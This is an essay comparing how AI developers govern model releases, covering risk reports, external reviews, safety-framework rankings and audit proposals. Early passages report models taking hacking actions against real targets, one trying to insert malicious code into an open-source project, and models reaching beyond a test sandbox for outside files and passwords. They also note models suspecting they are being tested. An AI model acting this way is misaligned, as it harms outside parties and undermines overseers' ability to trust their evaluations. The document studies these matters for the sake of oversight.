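In the August Risk Report, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", mainly because of an outside test. In late July, the UK AI Security Institute ran one hacking challenge 122 times with models from more than one developer, and gave them internet access. In ten runs, the models took a total of 19 actions against real targets. Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of these, one of which was an attempt to slip malicious code into an open-source project.

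Anthropic wrote that its own arguments probably still supported a rating of "very low", but that it had chosen the higher rating of "low" because it had become less certain. To its credit, the company let outside evidence override its own staff's detailed argument before it had read the institute's transcripts. But the higher rating had no visible effect on releases. Anthropic launched Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 in September with the same rating, and its policy does not name a rating at which it would have to stop.

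The difference between the two labels is also less exact than it looks. In June, Anthropic corrected the safety report for Mythos 5 because its summary gave the alignment risk as "low" while the main text gave it as "very low". Seven weeks later, "low" had become the official rating.

Anthropic gave a copy of Mythos 5 access to its internal messages, documents and code, and asked it to check whether the draft was honest. The model's review, completed in 24 minutes, is how the public knows that Anthropic's staff disagreed about the August rating. It disclosed that the decision to raise the rating was "genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides. The model also criticised one section as too reassuring, and objected that Anthropic had redacted an entire incident that was among the most informative about the models' alignment. Anthropic called the criticisms fair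 and published them, but did not restore the incident.

Few companies would have published that. Still, a review by the developer's own model is a poor substitute for one by an outsider, because the model has a conflict of interest, which Claude declared. Anthropic also has not disclosed who the senior people were, what each side argued, or whether the chief executive and the officer agreed.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust could have asked for an external review of the report, but had not done so when Anthropic published it. The trustees had held that power for less than four months at the time, so it is too early to conclude that they will not use it. But they had strong reason to use it here, because they knew, or could have known, that the company's leaders were divided over the rating and that Anthropic had just found an eleven-month gap in its safeguards. Mowshowitz thought they should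 at least ask next time.

### Who rated Mythos 5.2

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 on November 9, 2026, and, in its own assessment, again rated the risk of catastrophic misbehaviour as low. As with Mythos 5, it offered one model in two forms. Anyone can use Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards, while organisations must apply for Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

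METR, an outside organization, tested the model's capabilities and contributed a report on them to the system card (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*). Anthropic's own staff wrote the part on alignment risk, as an update to the August assessment.

Some of the evidence supports the rating. Help Net Security reported on a test in which Anthropic put its models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off computing environment. Mythos 5.2 used files or passwords from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. But Mythos 5.2 also suspected it was in a test more often than other recent Claude models did. The UK AI Security Institute found that an early version considered this possibility 96% of the time in one of its tests.

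METR had warned in March that this kind of suspicion could weaken the results of Anthropic's tests of Opus 4.6. An external reviewer might still have accepted the "low" rating, but no outsider is known to have judged it before Anthropic released the model.

### The two records side by side

| | Google DeepMind | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Has it held back a release? | It restricted Gemini 4 Argon to a limited group | It restricted Mythos Preview to selected defenders and delayed a general release until Fable 5's safeguards were ready |
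| Has an outsider judged its conclusions? | METR assessed its internal agents, but no outsider is known to have reviewed its case for a release | METR has reviewed its risk assessments at least five times, after the models were in use |
| Has it published dissent? | None is known | METR's disagreements, one internal review by named staff, and Claude's criticisms |
| Who approved the release? | A Launch Review forum with unnamed members | The policy names two roles, but the company rarely describes how they decided |

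Anthropic has a much better record than Google DeepMind on outside judgement and dissent, and OpenAI falls between them. OpenAI had many outsiders test Astra, but it has not said that any of them judged its conclusion, and it has published no disagreement within its Safety Advisory Group. The three companies look more alike on delays, since each has limited access to a powerful model because of the danger it posed.

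In all three cases, the company that made the model also set the limits. The US government is the only outsider known to have forced a leading model off the market. In June it made Anthropic withdraw two models for its own reasons.

A fair comparison would also need to include decisions that are not made public. For example, Anthropic has no plans to release Model 2, an internal model somewhat more capable than Mythos 5. Mowshowitz suggests that Anthropic may have built it for specialised internal work, may consider it too dangerous to sell, or may not want to help competitors. The public record would be the same if the Responsible Scaling Officer had refused to approve its release.

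Google's record is even harder to interpret. The company has published nothing that would show an outsider whether its Launch Review forum sent several Gemini models back for months of extra work or approved every one at the first meeting. It also has less reason than Anthropic to start publishing this, because its framework does not require it to record or disclose a disagreement.

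## What comparative studies find, and whether any other developer does better

Anthropic comes first in three rankings of AI developers' safety practices, while second place varies between OpenAI and Google DeepMind. None of the rankings was designed to measure who can stop a release, so the detailed results are more useful here than the overall scores. Those results also point to three companies outside the leading group, G42, Naver and Microsoft, that promise a check Anthropic lacks or has only in a weaker form.

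### Three rankings

The most detailed comparison comes from SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk management. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They counted only what each company had written in its framework, and gave lower marks for phrases like "we may consider" than for firm promises. They expected low scores because the benchmark industries have had decades to develop their methods.

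The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is much broader, grading nine companies on 37 indicators, including safety benchmarks, whistleblowing and military work. The institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, gathered public evidence up to June 3, 2026, and sent the companies a questionnaire, which five answered. Seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew best, using their own judgment of how to weight the indicators.

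AI Lab Watch (2025), a project by Zach Stein-Perlman, scored companies largely on their practices, such as the tests they run and the safety research they support.

| Ranking | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stelling and colleagues (framework text) | 34% | 33% | 20% | 21% |
| Future of Life Institute, July 2026 (text and conduct, out of 4.3) | 2.66 | 2.28 | 2.01 | 1.32 |
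| AI Lab Watch, July 2025 (mostly conduct) | 27% | 17% | 21% | 5% |

Google DeepMind overtakes OpenAI in the last ranking mainly because it scored 56% for supporting safety research, against OpenAI's 37%. It also scored 26% for planning, where OpenAI scored zero. Both are strengths, but neither concerns who approves a Gemini model.

Meta's position varies even more. Stelling and colleagues scored it a point above Google DeepMind because Meta had written more explicit commitments, while Google relied on phrases such as "if deemed necessary". AI Lab Watch gave Meta only 5%. Both results can be right, since a company can promise more than it does. Stelling and colleagues mention that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, despite promising to share its test results, but they graded only text, so this could not lower xAI's score.

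METR compared the same twelve companies by recording which elements each framework contains, without scoring them. It found accountability measures in all twelve. Stelling and colleagues gave the twelve a median of 20% for governance. METR counts outside oversight as present even if a framework has only one sentence about the possibility, so its count shows what developers think a framework should mention. Stelling and colleagues' scores are a better guide to how much developers have promised.

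### What the governance scores reward

Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic 49% on governance, G42 38%, OpenAI 35% and Google DeepMind 11%. Anthropic's score is for its May 2025 policy, which contained the promise to pause that Anthropic dropped in February 2026.

OpenAI did better than Anthropic on two of the criteria that matter most for overruling an executive:

| Criterion | Anthropic | OpenAI |
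|---|---|---|
| A board committee that oversees risk decisions | 25% | 90% |
| A committee that advises management on risk | 10% | 90% |
| An executive risk officer | 75% | 0% |
| An oversight body outside the board | 75% | 0% |
| Protection for staff who speak up | 90% | 25% |

The Future of Life Institute's *Risk Governance* (2025), an earlier scoresheet on almost the same criteria, gives the weights. Anthropic led OpenAI by ten points, 48% to 38%. Risk culture made up a tenth of the total, but Anthropic scored 63% on it and OpenAI 12%, which accounts for about five of the ten points. More than half of those five came from the criterion on speaking up. Protecting staff who object helps a board learn of disputes it might otherwise never hear about, but it doesn't give anyone the power to settle them.

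OpenAI's score of zero for outside oversight is also out of date. Its framework predates its agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware by six months, so a study of the framework's text doesn't cover those agreements, which are the strongest check on OpenAI's executives.

Google DeepMind's score fell for the opposite reason. In July 2025 it scored 90% for having a committee that advises management, but Stelling and colleagues lowered that score after version 3.0 removed the names of its councils. The lower score seems fair because outsiders can no longer hold Google to the arrangement.

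The Future of Life Institute's panel gave Anthropic a B for governance and accountability, OpenAI a C and Google DeepMind a C-. Three of the four indicators in that area concern whistleblowing, so these grades depend heavily on how well a company treats employees who raise concerns.

The panel grades the frameworks separately. Anthropic's grade surprisingly rose from a C+ in the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), to a B- after the rewrite that ended its promise to pause. Yet one reviewer wrote that the retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Other reviewers may have valued the new policy's detail more highly, or the panel's one new member may have shifted the average. Outsiders can't tell why the grade rose because the institute keeps individual grades confidential.

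The reviewers' comments are more useful than their grades. They want OpenAI to stop its leaders from overriding the Safety Advisory Group, and they could not tell which body at Google, if any, can halt a deployment without the executives' agreement. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic has "no independent audit and minimal external footprint", which is hard to accept because METR had reviewed Anthropic's arguments about risk several times before the evidence deadline. The reviewer may have meant a formal audit, which those reviews were not.

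OpenAI's answers to the questionnaire also revealed that outside testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use", so outsiders gave no warning about the risks of that use before it began. But the institute acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies tell it, and its evidence ends before the Hugging Face breach and the release of Astra. None of these researchers watched a company decide that its safeguards were sufficient.

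### What OpenAI's framework obliges it to do

Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) examine a single document in more depth in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation*. They use affordance analysis, a method for working out what an object enables people to do, whatever its makers say about it. They sort passages of OpenAI's framework for the chief executive, the Safety Advisory Group and the board's safety committee by whether each one allows, encourages, discourages or requests an action or, most strongly, demands or refuses it.

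The researchers found that OpenAI's framework makes many requests but no demands. It requests tests for dangerous abilities, advice from the advisory group, and oversight from the board, but it allows the chief executive to bypass all the tests and reject all the advice. The only provision in their strongest category protects him by denying the advisory group any way to block his decisions. They concluded that the framework guarantees no safety practice.

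The method partly determines this conclusion. Coggins and colleagues treat even the board's power to reverse a decision as a request, because the framework is "materially nothing more than a PDF file". By that standard no company's policy could demand anything, and Anthropic's would presumably fail too, though they did not analyse it. A court or regulator can turn a request into an obligation, as happened to the safety committee's powers a month after the paper came out, when the attorneys general reached their agreements with OpenAI.

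Two of the paper's other claims are weaker. It describes Altman as a co-leader of the safety committee, citing an announcement from May 2024, but he was no longer a member that September. It also argues that because OpenAI dropped the "Medium" label from the framework, the company encourages the release of models with Medium abilities. Dropping the label means only that OpenAI requires no extra safeguards below High.

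Still, Coggins and colleagues are right about the chief executive's powers under the framework, and the Future of Life Institute's panel read it the same way.

### The other developers

The table relies mainly on Stelling and colleagues, who read the frameworks in force in 2025. For Meta and xAI, it also uses the institute's comments from July 2026, made after both companies updated their frameworks.

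| Developer | Who decides | Who can overrule them | Promised outside audit or review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | A leadership team | The board has no stated power over deployment | None that binds it; outside experts help "where relevant" |
| Microsoft | Executive officers or their delegates | No clear board power | None that binds it, but internal auditors cover the framework |
| Amazon | Senior leadership receives the test results | No clear board power | None reported |
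| xAI | Nobody named | No oversight body | None that binds it |
| NVIDIA | Risk teams may intervene, but their roles are unclear | No clear board power | None reported |
| G42 | A governance board of four officers reviews the evidence | Unclear | A yearly audit of compliance |
| Magic | Unclear; an internal team runs the tests | No clear board power | None reported |
| Naver | The board or a risk management committee | The board, where it decides itself | None reported |

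Among the five large companies at the top of the table, Meta had made one of the firmest promises: it would stop development if a model reached its critical threshold and safeguards could not reduce the risk. But a model reached that threshold only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. In the test case of the Monday launch, a competitor already sells a comparable model, so Meta could conclude that its own model does not meet that condition. It would then have no duty to stop, however easily its staff had broken the safeguards. The institute's reviewers found that Meta has since also retreated from its promise to pause.

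xAI's record is worse. Its draft framework, from February 2025, contained specific capability thresholds and committed the company to having outsiders test its safeguards. In July it released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds on tests of hacking ability. The final framework, published in August, omitted those thresholds and said only that xAI "may" give outside testers unredacted documents. A year later the institute's reviewers still found no link between crossing a threshold and deciding on a release.

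Amazon and NVIDIA have stronger practices in other areas, but these would not help an employee who thinks a launch is a mistake. Amazon devotes nearly three pages to protecting its models from theft, and it scored higher on this than any other company. NVIDIA promises regular drills so that staff know how to respond in an emergency.

Several other developers have no framework to examine. Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai had not published one when the institute graded them.

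### Three promises that go further than Anthropic's

Naver, a South Korean internet company, makes the strongest promise, which is that its board or its risk management committee will make the final decision on a risky system. A general rule of this kind would be a much stronger check than Anthropic's, because Anthropic's board has to approve a Risk Report only when an argument about competitors plays a major role. If the directors had to approve Monday's launch, the chief executive could not go ahead just by declaring the staff overcautious.

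But the wording leaves it unclear when the committee decides instead, and whether its members are independent of management. Naver also scored only 10% for how it reports risks to senior management and the board. Its directors could therefore have the final say without learning that the safety staff had broken the safeguards. Stelling and colleagues read only the framework, so their study doesn't show whether Naver's board has ever refused a model.

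G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, has a Frontier AI Governance Board made up of its chief responsible AI officer, head of responsible AI, head of technology risk and general counsel. None of them is responsible for selling models, whereas OpenAI's rules would allow a head of product to sit on its Safety Advisory Group. G42 also promises to give the board detailed test results at least every six months. It is less clear whether the board can refuse a release that executives want, and Stelling and colleagues gave it only partial credit for challenging management.

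G42's other notable promise is a yearly outside audit, but the auditor checks only whether G42 has complied with its framework. In the test case, such an auditor might confirm that staff wrote the required report, that the right people received it and that someone with authority approved the launch. The company would then pass the audit even though its safety staff thought the model was dangerous.

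Anthropic made a similar commitment in its May 2025 policy, to an outside compliance review about once a year, limited to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". In 2026, the institute's panel still credited Anthropic with outside compliance reviews, as well as external reviews of its Risk Reports. METR's reviews address the harder question of whether Anthropic's conclusions are right, so G42's audit is not clearly the stronger check.

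G42's ranking also calls for caution because SaferAI helped write the company's framework, and SaferAI's researchers then ranked it third of twelve. The researchers disclose this and publish their reasons for every score, but a company that gets help with its policy from the people who set the criteria will probably score well. The researchers also suggest that companies with less capable models can promise more because they face less pressure to carry out their promises. A strict rule for models at a dangerous threshold barely constrains a company that has no such model.

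Microsoft's promise is more modest but probably easier to copy. The company places its framework under "independent internal audit". Internal auditors are employees, but in large companies they usually report to a committee of the board, so the executives whose work they examine have less power over them. Microsoft scored 50% on this criterion, the highest of the twelve companies. Anthropic scored 25%, and OpenAI scored zero. Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether Microsoft's auditors assess the risks themselves or only check that staff followed the procedure.

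### Proposals for a stronger check

Stelling and colleagues calculated what a company would score if it copied the best provision any of the twelve developers had written on each criterion. It would score 75% for governance, compared with the median of 20%, but only 28% for analysing risk, which includes setting a measurable limit on it. The immature science is therefore a fair excuse for vague standards, but a poor one for weak governance, which developers could improve a lot by copying existing provisions.

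A score of 75% would not guarantee that anyone could refuse a release, though, because a company could earn points for a risk officer, an advisory committee, an auditor and an oversight trust without giving any of them that power.

The easiest reform is the institute's recommendation that OpenAI remove its leaders' power to override the Safety Advisory Group. OpenAI could do this by deleting a few sentences. But the chief executive appoints the group, so he could still choose members unlikely to refuse him. The reform would work much better if the board's safety committee made the appointments.

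A second proposal comes from banking and other high-risk industries, which separate the managers who take risks from the staff who challenge them, and use internal auditors to examine both. Stelling and colleagues could not tell whether Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is supposed to make decisions or challenge them, and the job appears to include both. An internal auditor who reported to the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust could check the officer's work, rerun a few safeguard tests and tell the directors about a serious disagreement before launch. OpenAI's safety committee, which has no known staff of its own, would benefit even more from such an auditor.

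Outside audits could also go beyond procedure. Brundage and colleagues' four levels of assurance would show how thoroughly an auditor had examined a company, and regulators could demand a higher level for a more dangerous model. Any such audit would need the company to promise that outsiders can report their findings without interference. When Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve companies, none had made this promise, and all scored zero on it. Anthropic has since moved towards it by letting METR disclose when the company has redacted a review.

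*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, would stop companies from setting their own standards. Within six months, government agencies would publish a common scale of hazards and the safeguards required at each level. Independent examiners would then work inside the companies to make sure they complied, and companies that hid known risks would face penalties. The proposal compares this with federal supervision of banks and nuclear plants, and with the Pentagon's practice of stationing inspectors in its contractors' factories.

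Examiners inside the company would not review as late as METR does, because they could read the safety staff's findings on the Friday before a Monday launch. A public standard would also give them a more definite test than "acceptable". But the agencies would have to write, in six months, the precise standards that developers say the science cannot yet support. The agencies could start with crude tests and improve them later.

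### Objections

The most obvious objection is that a serious audit requires weeks of engineers' time as well as the auditor's fee, which would burden a small developer more than Google. The answer is to require the full audit only when a model crosses a dangerous threshold. Most small developers would then never need one, and large developers would need one for a few models a year.

Secrecy is a stronger objection to outside auditors than to internal ones, who already work for the company. Resident examiners could read sensitive documents on the company's premises without taking copies. But after the Commerce Department's action against Anthropic in June 2026, developers could reasonably worry that officials would use an examiner's access for purposes other than safety. A law creating examiners would need to limit what they could pass on and to whom.

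The shortage of experts is harder to solve. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators while people still question the state of the science and the evaluators' independence. An auditor with poor tests could approve a dangerous model and create false confidence. But an auditor does not always have to make a new scientific judgement. In the test case, the company's own staff have already broken the safeguards, so the auditor would only have to confirm their results and make sure that somebody with the power to stop the launch had seen them.

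Payment may be the most serious problem. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI and Google DeepMind offer to pay their outside testers, which limits the testers' independence. It also found that other companies disclose little about how free their testers are to publish. Relying on unpaid reviewers is unrealistic because thorough work is expensive.

It would be better for developers to pay for audits without choosing the auditors. Each developer could contribute to a common fund, and a public body could appoint the auditors for fixed terms. A developer could not then punish an unwelcome finding by hiring someone else the following year. The Trust's power to approve Anthropic's external reviewers is a small step in this direction.
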